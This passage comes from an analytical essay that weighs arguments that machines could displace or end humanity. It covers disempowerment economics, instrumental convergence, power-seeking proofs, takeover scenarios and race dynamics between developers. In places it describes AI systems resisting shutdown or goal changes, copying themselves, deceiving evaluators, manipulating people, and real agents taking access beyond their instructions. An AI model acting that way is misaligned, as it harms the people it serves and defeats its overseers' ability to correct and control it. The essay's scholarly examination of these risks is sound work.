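so *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.30/1.03), or about 20 years. The table sets the resources in use at the start to 100. Its last column keeps the same shares but supposes that the total cannot grow, as with land.

| Year | Machine share | Human-run activity if the total grows | Human-run activity if the total is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 9% | 133 | 91 |
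| 20 | 52% | 179 | 48 |
| 30 | 92% | 240 | 8 |

The same change in shares can leave people displaced but comfortable, or close to extinction, depending on whether the total can grow. If it can, people have more than twice as much after 30 years as at the start, though they run only a small part of the economy. If the total is fixed, they have lost more than nine-tenths of what they had, and many might not survive.

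The example assumes that both growth rates hold for decades, although few things grow by 30% a year for that long. At 10% a year, machine-run activity would take 70 years to catch up. The example also assumes that nobody taxes the faster-growing sector to support the slower one. Most importantly, it counts machine-run activity as a loss to people. If people own an automated farm and eat what it grows, they gain when it expands.

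People might survive even if machines greatly outnumbered them. The physicist Max Tegmark, in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), classifies life by what it can redesign. Bacteria can redesign neither their bodies nor their behaviour within a lifetime. People can learn new behaviour but can't change their bodies much, and advanced machines could redesign both. Tegmark doesn't conclude that people must disappear. In some of his scenarios machines conquer humanity, but in others they protect people, keep some of them as if in a zoo, or live alongside them under property law.

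The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson ranks systems by the energy that flows through each kilogram of them, which rises from stars to plants to animals to technological societies. He thinks a technological singularity would be one more step in this long series, and that people and machines may coexist after it. The history of life partly supports him. Bacteria have flourished since animals arrived, but Neanderthals, who lived much as early modern humans did, died out after modern humans spread into their territory.

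*Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a closer union proposed by the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg. Humans and AI might come to function as a single "evolutionary individual", as two microbes did when they fused into the first complex cell. Descendants of one of those microbes still supply energy in our cells but can no longer live anywhere else. People who coexisted with machines on such terms would survive but still be displaced.

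Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, argue that machines could not win a contest for resources because humans control those resources and would not allow technical agents to take over. They also argue that machines pose no danger to humanity until they can fully reproduce themselves, and in 2013 the only artificial agents that reproduced were computer viruses. They expect people to augment their own intelligence with technology instead.

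The point about reproduction still holds for industry, though it is weaker for software now that AI systems have copied themselves. The point about control is more doubtful, because particular people, firms and governments hold the resources, rather than humanity as a whole. Each may find it profitable to hand a little more work and decision-making to machines, without anyone choosing the total result.

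### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how such a handover could happen without a rebellion or a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Economies, states and cultures now serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more. People overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

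A person can buy a coffee because growers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because the customer earns wages too. Labour has received around 60% of American national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, workers would no longer receive most of the income, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. Firms that kept people in charge of decisions would lose ground to rivals that handed those decisions to AI.

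Binder's point that governments need citizens as taxpayers and soldiers applies to other work too. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs human police has to consider whether they will obey. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. This is the best evidence for their argument, because it comes from real societies where the government depends less on its citizens. It isn't conclusive, because Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, though its democratic institutions were older than its oil industry.

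Culture is a less familiar case. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now also produce and spread ideas. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about it became training data for later AI models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because machines reproduced it easily.

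Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People might be richer than ever, through shares or government payments, but still have little influence over what the economy makes or what the state does. In absolute disempowerment, people could not meet even their basic needs, because machine-run businesses would outbid them for land, energy and materials.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That is open to doubt, because customers who had lost their wages would buy less, which might deprive AI companies of revenue, and voters who had lost their jobs might elect a government that restricted AI. Kulveit and colleagues discuss such resistance, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to turn law and opinion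 against it. Their conclusion follows only if resistance fails almost everywhere or comes too late.

### When wages fall below subsistence

An employer who can choose freely will not pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. Let *r* be the price of an hour of machine time and *h* the number of machine hours that replace one hour of human work. The highest wage the job can then pay is

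*w* = *h* × *r*

Machine labour drives wages below subsistence when, in every job a worker could do, *w* is less than the worker needs per hour to live on.

If Binder's $30,000 robot ran day and night for five years and used 10 cents' worth of electricity an hour, it would cost about 80 cents an hour. If it also worked as fast as a person, someone competing with it could earn at most $6.40 in an eight-hour day. That would not cover rent and food in a rich country, although cheap machine labour would also make many goods cheaper.

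Economists often answer with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 pages of software or clean 10 rooms in an hour, while a person can write 1 page or clean 5 rooms. The machine gives up 10 pages of software for each room it cleans, but the person gives up only a fifth of a page. Both are better off if the person cleans, the machine writes, and they exchange a clean room for any amount of software between a fifth of a page and 10 pages.

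The principle guarantees that some such trade is better than none, but not that it pays enough to live on. If anyone can rent another machine for $1 an hour, cleaning a room will pay 10 cents, and the person will make 50 cents an hour. Wages stay high only while machine time is scarce. A shortage of chips or electricity would limit machines to their most valuable uses, which would raise *r* and leave well-paid work for people, but an industrial explosion would gradually end that shortage.

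Horses could still pull carts after farmers had tractors, but farmers bred far fewer of them once a horse's work was worth less than its feed. Unlike horses, people could respond by working for one another and ignoring the machines. They would still need land, energy and materials, so this would work only if they had kept enough of these or could still afford to buy them.

Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, based on simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first as machines take over tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over all of them. One intuitive explanation is that machines make human work more valuable while many necessary tasks still require people, but when only a few such tasks remain, everyone competes to do them. If the model is right, healthy wages in the early years of automation would be weak evidence that people were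 safe.

### Ownership, law, votes and human company

People can live without wages if they own the machines or receive part of what the machines produce. If world output grew tenfold, a 5% tax on it, shared equally, would give everyone half of today's average income. So a rich machine economy could easily afford to support everybody. But people who owned nothing and did no work that anyone needed might not be able to secure that support.

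Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. A government that taxes its citizens' work needs them to prosper, but if it instead pays them an income from AI profits, it has power over them and loses less by ignoring them. Ownership has a different weakness. If shareholders let AI systems make every decision because people decide too slowly, they would keep the profits but might lose the ability to judge what their companies were doing.

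Law offers some protection because machines cannot now own property or hold public office in their own right, and legislatures would have to change the law before they could. Legislatures could also require a person to approve certain decisions. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may come to draft and interpret laws too complex for people to follow, and that some AI systems might in effect own themselves. This is possible, but each step would give legislatures and courts a chance to refuse, although competition between countries would put any country that refused at a disadvantage.

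Pensioners in most rich countries do little paid work, yet they keep their votes and governments go on paying their pensions. This is a counterexample to the idea that people lose political power once the economy stops needing them. It is limited, though, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and the government still needs those workers.

Some demand for human work might survive even if machines did everything better, because many people want a human priest, nurse or footballer. ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026) cites a survey in which 82% of consumers preferred human customer support, and more than half disliked or hated the use of AI in customer support. Companies are keeping their chatbots anyway. Such preferences create jobs only if customers will pay for human service or switch to a company that offers it.

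### Call centres and the labour market

Hendrycks treats automation as a sign that natural selection favours AI over humans. Call centres are a sensible place to look for automation because their work consists mostly of language. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, reports that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the last eight of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009.

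The decline began in rich countries as generative AI spread, according to ETV Bharat's account of the findings. The timing suggests that AI is a cause, but it doesn't rule out others, such as weaker demand or earlier over-hiring. Revelio Labs notes that in middle- and lower-income countries, call centres had been one of the most reliable ways into formal office work, and that route is now shrinking. Employment is falling by an average of about 2% a year, a rate at which it would take 35 years to halve, though the decline could speed up as AI improves.

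AI may also create work in some places. An early AI feature for translating eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%, according to research described in Fortune (2026). The economist Emma Harrington suggests that AI could similarly make it easier for companies to hire abroad by lowering language barriers. That would help call-centre workers in poorer countries, at least while companies still need people to take the calls.

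For now, AI and people share most customer-support work. ETV Bharat cites an industry report in which 76% of conversations involve both, while AI alone resolves only 9%. As AI takes the easy queries, human staff get harder ones, and some have moved into supervising AI agents. This fits the early stage of the Korinek and Suh model, in which machines make the remaining human work more valuable, but it also fits a future in which machines never take over that remaining work.

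A 5.3% fall in one occupation is very far from the displacement of a species. Machines replaced far more jobs in weaving and arithmetic, and people moved into other work. For the economic argument to hold, jobs would have to disappear in nearly every occupation, including those that workers normally move into, and labour's share of national income would have to fall towards zero. People would also have to lose control of whatever income replaced their wages.

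Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures of that loss, including AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. Call-centre headcounts measure none of these. A company that replaced all its call-centre staff with AI would still have human owners and managers, who could hire people again if customers left.

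## Humanity as mere matter: the argument from indifference

According to the argument from indifference, a single machine could end humanity without any hostility, provided it is powerful enough and has a goal that takes no account of people. People and the places they live are material that the machine could use for something else, just as builders who want the ground pour concrete over an ants' nest without having anything against ants. Selection and competition, by contrast, would take many machines and probably many years to push people aside.

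### Paperclips, chess and atoms

The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined well-meaning programmers who mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of making paperclips. The superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal.

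Later versions often alter the story. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, the journalist Mark O'Connell (2026) describes a machine that carries out a stationery company's order with no sense of proportion. In Bostrom's version, the makers give the machine the wrong goal, and it pursues that goal however intelligent it is. O'Connell spent months listening to people who took such scenarios seriously and was not persuaded. He saw in them a rationalism that, at its extremes, could amount to a kind of madness. But the argument is not weaker because paperclips are a silly goal, since Bostrom needed an arbitrary one to make his point.

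In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro began with a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers take special care, he argued, it will resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources, because all of these would help it win. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody counteracts them.

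Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They do not expect anyone to tell an AI to make paperclips. According to an account in The Spectator, they argue that a superintelligence would have goals quite foreign to ours because developers grow an AI through training and cannot count on getting the goals they train for. They also say it could do a thousand years of human thinking in a month.

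Proto Thema's *Μπορεί η Tεχνητή Nοημοσύνη να αφανίσει την ανθρωπότητα;* ("Can artificial intelligence wipe out humanity?"), a Greek report on a CNN analysis from September 2026, relays Soares's argument that a system may make the world uninhabitable for people if it seeks more computing resources for its goal and has no reason to protect them.

The argument has four premises:

1. A sufficiently capable system has goals and acts to achieve them.
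2. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, so the system will try to get them.
3. Its goals do not include human survival.
4. Nobody can stop it.

### Goals without human drives

In *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, Cashmore (2026) objects that people imagine machines rising against humanity because they attribute human emotions and drives to machines. This is a good objection to films about vengeful robots, but it is weaker against Omohundro's argument, in which the robot's only goal is to win at chess.

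Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, dislikes the word "drive" for much the same reason as Cashmore. He points out that people have no urge to fill in their tax returns, but do it because failing to would get in the way of other things they want. A machine could likewise acquire computers to serve its other goals, without any urge to have them. Cashmore also accepts that an unfeeling system that rewrites its own code to compete for resources could develop a tendency to preserve itself. That would worry Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. In an interview reported by Fortune, he said that building machines much smarter than us with their own preservation goals would be "like creating a competitor to humanity".

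It is less clear that a capable system must have goals at all. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses a model by the engineer Eric Drexler, in which advanced AI takes the form of many separate services and need not be an agent. Chalmers doubted that people would stop at systems without goals, and so far he has been right, since AI companies now sell agents. But most of these agents work on finite tasks that users give them.

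A goal that can be completed seems much safer than the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow (2024) gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Inventing new technology or taking you apart for your atoms would only delay the delivery.

Bostrom's answer is that even a limited goal can leave room for endless effort. A machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them, count them, and then use more resources to count them again, since it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. Suppose that it starts with a 1% doubt and each recount halves what is left. The *n*th recount then raises its confidence by

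0.01 / 2<sup>*n*</sup>

The gain from another recount is always above zero, so a machine with no reason to avoid recounting will never stop. But suppose the machine slightly prefers to use less electricity or leave other people's property alone, and this preference takes just 0.01 percentage points off the value of each recount. The sixth recount gains 0.016 points, so it is worth doing. The seventh gains only 0.008, so the machine stops after six.

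Bostrom acknowledges that his example assumes gathering resources has no relevant downside for the machine. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin adds that such arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If even the tiniest increase in the chance of success counts, a machine with the goal of making 32 paperclips still promotes that goal by counting them for the millionth time. Few people would say the same of a person who behaved that way.

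### Useful things and the price of getting them

The second premise rests on Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that some things are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources. With mature technology, he argues, matter and energy could serve almost any purpose. Even a machine whose goals concerned only its home planet could use material from elsewhere to build defences around it.

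In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad separates three claims that are often conflated in the instrumental convergence thesis: that power and resources would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents will pursue them, and that many agents will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third supports the prediction of catastrophe, and it does not follow from the others. Thorstad would find money useful for many of his goals and hopes that his employer will pay him every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him, but he isn't trying to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

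Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals would give a machine reason to seek power. Thorstad examines the best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). In a simplified case, a machine can either let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room where it can choose among three others. If nothing is known about its goals, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a 75% chance that it will avoid shutdown.

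Thorstad replies with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with nine harmless internal states, such as counting different kinds of sheep, that the machine can never leave. By the same reasoning, the machine now has a 75% chance of entering Dreamland, so the danger would be easy to remove. The objection that a sensible machine would treat the nine states as effectively the same abandons the method of counting outcomes, which was the reason for expecting the machine to avoid shutdown.

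Thorstad also doubts that real goals resemble a random draw. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling his preferences among these outcomes would make him a criminal, but that does not mean he came close to being one, because his upbringing did not set his preferences at random. Training does not set an AI's goals at random either, though it may still produce the wrong ones.

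Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a machine's goals are random, and asks which choices it would then favour. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, keep present desires intact, or allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or gathering resources as such. Even the bias towards keeping present desires is in dispute, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, a machine could rationally let people correct it.

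In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) gives the most useful result for the replacement thesis. He partly defends instrumental convergence, but proves that no single scale of power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer in every situation. One of his examples compares three options when there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets a machine rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. Option C lets it choose any outcome with certainty. The table shows how well each option serves two kinds of machine, on a scale from 0 to 1.

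| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content with every outcome except one | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Content with only one outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The first machine prefers A to B and the second prefers B to A, so which of the two gives more power depends on the machine's goals. But every machine does at least as well with C, absolute power, as with any other option. The argument is therefore most predictive for a machine that has a good chance of nearly absolute power. It is not very predictive for a machine that has strong rivals, because seeking power is then risky and may rule out things the machine wants.

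The machines Tarsney considers care only about outcomes, but he notes that a real one might dislike the act of seizing power, whatever its outcome. He also leaves open how far gaining power means taking it from others. For example, if a group of friends orders pizza and each would accept any toppings another suggested, each has complete power over the pizza. They come into conflict when they want different things and nobody gives way.

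### Would its goals leave people out?

Bostrom argues that intelligence and final goals are independent, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. A machine could be brilliant at planning even if its only goal were to calculate the digits of pi. This shows that great intelligence does not guarantee concern for people, but it does not show how likely developers are to build a machine without that concern. Bostrom thought a simple goal such as making paperclips would be easier to build than humanlike values, which was plausible in 2012, when people pictured programmers writing the goal by hand.

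Thorstad thinks language models have weakened this picture. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused, saying that the aim of curing cancer is to save lives and end suffering. So a system can now understand what a badly worded request is for. The refusal is weaker evidence about what the system would do with real power, because a system can know the right answer without acting on it, and a deceptive one would give the same reply. Thorstad grants that misaligned goals can be hard to detect.

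Training sometimes produces unintended goals. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such agents are very simple, and that nobody has found an unintended goal remotely bad enough to threaten humanity. Some misalignment is almost certain, but it could be as minor as putting slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The third premise requires a machine that gives human survival so little weight that other goals easily outweigh it.

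Several of the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 have exceeded their instructions, which offers some evidence about the earlier stages of this argument. Examples include the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the breach of an Australian Medicare data portal, which Cashmore mentions. These cases support the claim that a system can take access nobody gave it while working on an ordinary task and without ill will, but they are not evidence that such a system would consume the biosphere.

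That would take a goal that lasted for years and across many situations. In a discussion on the newsletter Human Progress, one side argued that today's models don't defend any lasting objective and only role-play in ways that depend on context. The other side agreed that models have no stable drive to survive, but answered that they sometimes act to prevent a shutdown and so are not wholly indifferent to it. Both can be right, because an agent can be dangerous for a short time without having a long-term plan for the world.

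### The price of sparing people

Even a machine that cared very little about people might leave them alone if it had to give up almost nothing to do so. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a machine that collected the rest would lose very little by leaving us our share. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that "even a tiny share" of what a superintelligence could provide would guarantee someone a very long and very good life. He was discussing a friendly machine, but the same reasoning applies to one that is barely friendly. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has similarly argued that slight concern might be enough to keep people alive.

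Soares has replied that sparing humanity would still take some resources, and that a machine with no concern for people would not give up even a very small amount. Slight concern would protect people only if it were for the right thing. For example, a machine that had come to value friendly conversation a little might use fewer resources by generating both sides of the conversation itself than by keeping eight billion people alive. Soares adds that people could cause trouble out of proportion to their size, because a species that has built one superintelligence could build a second to compete with it.

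Yudkowsky compares Earth's share of sunlight to the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune, which is $77. He points out that a billionaire does not give a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it. But many billionaires give away far more to causes they care about, so the comparison mostly leads back to the earlier disagreement about whether the machine would care at all.

The human treatment of animals also offers some support to both sides. People set aside land for wildlife they will never see, which suggests that slight concern can be effective when acting on it requires little sacrifice. But they have also caused a steep decline in wild mammals, mostly without wishing them harm.

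Timing makes it harder to judge how much a machine would give up by sparing people. In the long run, it would give up less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. But its industry would have to start on Earth, where it would need to limit growth before it overheated the planet or covered the farmland, and wait until it could expand in space. A machine without rivals would lose a few years out of a future that might last billions, but one with rivals could fall too far behind to catch up. So a concern for people that is strong enough to protect them under one secure machine might be too weak when several are competing.

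### Servants, coolers and competitors

Machines might also keep people because people are useful. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026), the biophysicist Gregory Stock points out that people already work long hours to build server farms, chip plants and power stations, and to mine the rare earths that electronics require. A superintelligence that wanted servants could hardly improve on this arrangement, because the people doing the work believe that the machines serve them.

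This is a fair description of the AI industry, but people's work would stop protecting them once something else, such as Binder's robots, could do it more cheaply. Stock's own sketch of how a machine might get rid of humanity offers little comfort for the same reason, since the people in it build and train their own replacements. The machine waits a hundred years while people hand over their transport, food supply and factories and train robots to do everything they now do. Then it turns itself off, and the world goes dark.

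Stock does not think this will happen. He argues that AI "does best in a cold vacuum" and works poorly around water, so it would prefer space, which has no practical limit, to a wet planet that suits us. Human needs are also small compared with the energy such a machine could command. But computers are hard to cool in a vacuum, and Earth has the mines and factories that a machine would need to reach space. If it used up the planet before leaving, its departure would do little to help us.

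The scientist James Lovelock is known for the Gaia hypothesis that living things help to regulate the Earth. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that electronic beings would soon think far faster than people but would still need the planet to stay cool. Since living things help to keep it cool, he argued, the machines would want to preserve them, including people.

If Lovelock is right about the climate, his argument gives machines more reason to preserve forests and ocean plankton than to preserve people. A machine could keep the plants but not the farmers, who clear forests and burn fuel. It could also keep the planet cool enough for itself but too hot for us. And a sufficiently advanced industry might cool the Earth in other ways, such as shading it from space.

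In *Rise of artificial general intelligence*, Giorgio Buttazzo (2023), an engineer in Pisa, expects conflict instead. He reasons from nature that creatures that need energy can live together peacefully only while it is plentiful. He argues that a self-aware superintelligence would develop something like a survival instinct and gather all the energy it needed to sustain itself and progress. Once it could repair and improve itself, it would no longer depend on people, who would have almost no chance in a contest with it.

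Energy is abundant for now, as Stock says, because humanity uses so little of the available sunlight. It would become scarce, as Buttazzo expects, only if energy use kept doubling, so the disagreement is about whether the machine would keep growing. Buttazzo thinks it would because of a survival instinct but, as Cashmore objects, self-awareness does not require an animal's instincts. Even a machine that wanted to survive could be content with one power station. Omohundro and Bostrom argue more convincingly that extra energy would help the machine achieve whatever else it wanted, but this raises the questions about cost and restraint again.

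### Could anyone stop it?

Disputing the fourth premise seems hopeless if the machine is clever enough. Vinge's argument against relying on confinement applies here, and Buttazzo adds that switching off a dangerous system might itself be catastrophic, because so much of the economy would by then run on computers.

But even a very intelligent system would need some means of acting on the world, and the sceptics in Proto Thema's report object to particular steps in the disaster scenarios. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in computer science and microbiology, compares making a biological weapon to building Lego without instructions, and notes the controls on laboratories, materials and supply chains. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that nuclear systems are largely cut off from the internet. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to get in on a USB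 stick. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much more advanced system could manipulate people into doing its experiments for it.

These objections are good evidence that the AI systems of 2026 could not kill everyone. They are weaker against a machine that can wait, because controls that hold this year may lapse and people are connecting more equipment to AI. But Larsen's reply describes something that would probably have to succeed many times unnoticed.

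Soares puts the turning point at the stage when machines can build the factories and power systems needed to produce more machines, which he calls a new mechanical form of life. Until then, a superintelligence that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity and spare parts, so it would have a reason to keep people alive even if it had no concern for them. After that stage, it would no longer have this reason. But reaching it would require the work of a great many people for some years, and they could still refuse to do it.

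## Does technology set its own course?

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and society adapts to it. People could refuse to build an industry that can run without them, but if determinism is right, refusing would achieve little because somebody else would build it. Defenders of the replacement thesis rely on some version of this view when they infer where technology is heading from what machines could do.

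### Possible, default, most likely, inevitable

A prediction that machines will replace humanity can have any of four strengths:

1. It is possible, meaning that no law of nature rules it out.
2. It is the default, meaning that it will happen if people carry on as they are and nobody acts to prevent it.
3. It is most likely, even allowing for whatever people will do to prevent it.
4. It is inevitable, meaning that it will happen whatever anybody does.

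People often confuse what will happen if nobody intervenes with what is most likely to happen. In the early 1980s, the ozone layer was on course to keep thinning because the chemicals that destroyed it were cheap and useful. Then governments agreed to ban them. A forecaster who looked only at the chemistry and the sales figures would not have predicted the ban.

Most arguments for the replacement thesis support one of the two weaker claims, that replacement is possible or that it is the default. Binder's calculation shows that an industrial explosion is possible if machines can do all the work. Omohundro and Bostrom show how an indifferent machine could be deadly, but this becomes a claim about the default only if developers cannot reliably choose a machine's goals. Hendrycks argues directly about the default, as do Kulveit and colleagues, by describing where competition leads if nobody steps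 in. None of these arguments includes an estimate of how hard people will try to prevent replacement or how well they will do. The claim that replacement is the most likely outcome requires such an estimate, unless determinism is true.

### The case for inevitability

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that machines will take over all human jobs whatever anyone decides. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers only delay the water.

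Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Isolated societies also converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a professional army, although their ancestors had been separated from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that the computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

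Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor can hold a technology back. It is weaker evidence that a whole society can't, because nobody was trying to stop Hall and Héroult. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out everything that people could have built but didn't. People may also invent something and make little use of it. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but didn't build carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them.

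Bostrom makes a more careful claim in *The Future of Humanity*. His technological completion conjecture is that unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture does not specify when these capabilities will arrive or in what order. The order could matter a great deal, because a world that learned to align a superintelligence before building one would be much safer than a world that built it first. Luke Drago argues in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, that people can influence the order by speeding up some technologies relative to others.

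Competition gives determinists a better argument than the history of invention does. Barnett and colleagues compare two ways to clean rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a company with a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once without human cleaners. Companies that buy the robots will outdo those that don't, and the same goes for countries. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay or regulate such a technology, but not that they can give it up.

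Even if all this is true, it does not show that machines will replace humanity. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring medical cures and great abundance, and they want it sooner. Machines could do every job while people still owned them and decided what they did. The concession about delay also matters, because a delay might give people enough time to make the machines safe.

### A race between two developers

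A simple game shows why competition is hard to resist. Suppose that developers A and B can each race or pace themselves so that safety work keeps up. The numbers in the table are invented, and higher is better. A's result comes first in each pair. The middle column assumes that racing is safe, and the last column assumes that if either developer races, there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which both lose 10 points.

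| | Racing is safe | Racing risks disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B paces | 4, 0 | 2, −2 |
| A paces, B races | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

If racing is safe, A does better by racing whatever B does. A gets 4 points instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 1 point each, even though neither is reckless or wants this result. They would have had 3 each if both had held back.

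Verification can change what they do. Suppose they agree to pace and let inspectors in, and that the inspectors catch a cheat with probability *v*. If they do, the other side starts racing as well and the cheat ends up with 1 point instead of 4. On average, cheating then brings

4(1 − *v*) + 1*v* = 4 − 3*v*

The expected reward for cheating is less than 3, the reward for keeping the agreement, when *v*, the chance of catching a cheat, is above one in three. So inspectors can miss most cheating and still deter it. They have to catch much more of it if the prize is larger. If winning the race were worth 10 points, they would have to catch more than seven cheats in nine. They also have to catch the cheat before its lead becomes decisive. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme.

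If both sides fear disaster, as in the last column, A still does better to race if B races, but now does better to pace if B paces. It is therefore stable for both to race or for both to pace, and which happens depends on trust. If A thinks B will pace with probability *q*, pacing brings A an average of 5*q* − 2 points and racing brings 3*q* − 1, so A should pace if *q* is above one half. If only A fears disaster, B will race because it thinks racing is safe, and A will race too.

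If A feared disaster more, it could have reason to hold back without trusting B. If A believed that joining a race would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%, its payoff when B raced would be −3 for racing and −2 for pacing, so A should pace whatever B did. Much of the debate about slowing AI is therefore about which estimates of risk and payoff are right.

Real developers play against several rivals, and they play more than once. People outside the game can also reward them for caution. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. But he grants that the method works best for a company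 in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence.

### Choices and refusals

The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a qualified determinism in his 1967 essay "Do Machines Make History?". He thought that inventions come in a rough sequence, because nobody can build a steam mill without first learning from hand mills, and that each kind of machine favours certain ways of organising work. But he also argued that societies influence which inventions they get through what they pay for and reward. He concluded that determinism best fits the period when capitalism has set technical change loose but the institutions for guiding it are still weak.

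The historian David Noble found that engineers in American machine shops of the 1940s and 1950s had two ways to automate a metal-cutting machine. A skilled machinist could make one part while the machine recorded the movements, or a programmer in an office could write the instructions. Noble argued that managers preferred written programs partly because they took control away from the machinists. Efficiency explains some of the choice, since written programs could handle complicated aircraft parts. A determinist can correctly answer that automation came either way, but who held power over the machines was still open, and the replacement thesis is about that power.

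In his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that people have the most freedom to shape a technology when they first introduce it, because habits and investments later fix it in place. If so, refusing to connect AI to a power grid would be much easier than disconnecting it twenty years later.

People have also held back whole technologies. Barnett and colleagues discuss several examples and think restraint succeeds only where it requires little sacrifice. They explain convincingly that regulation could nearly end the growth of nuclear power in the United States because coal, oil, gas and dams also produce electricity. AI that could do any job would have no such substitute.

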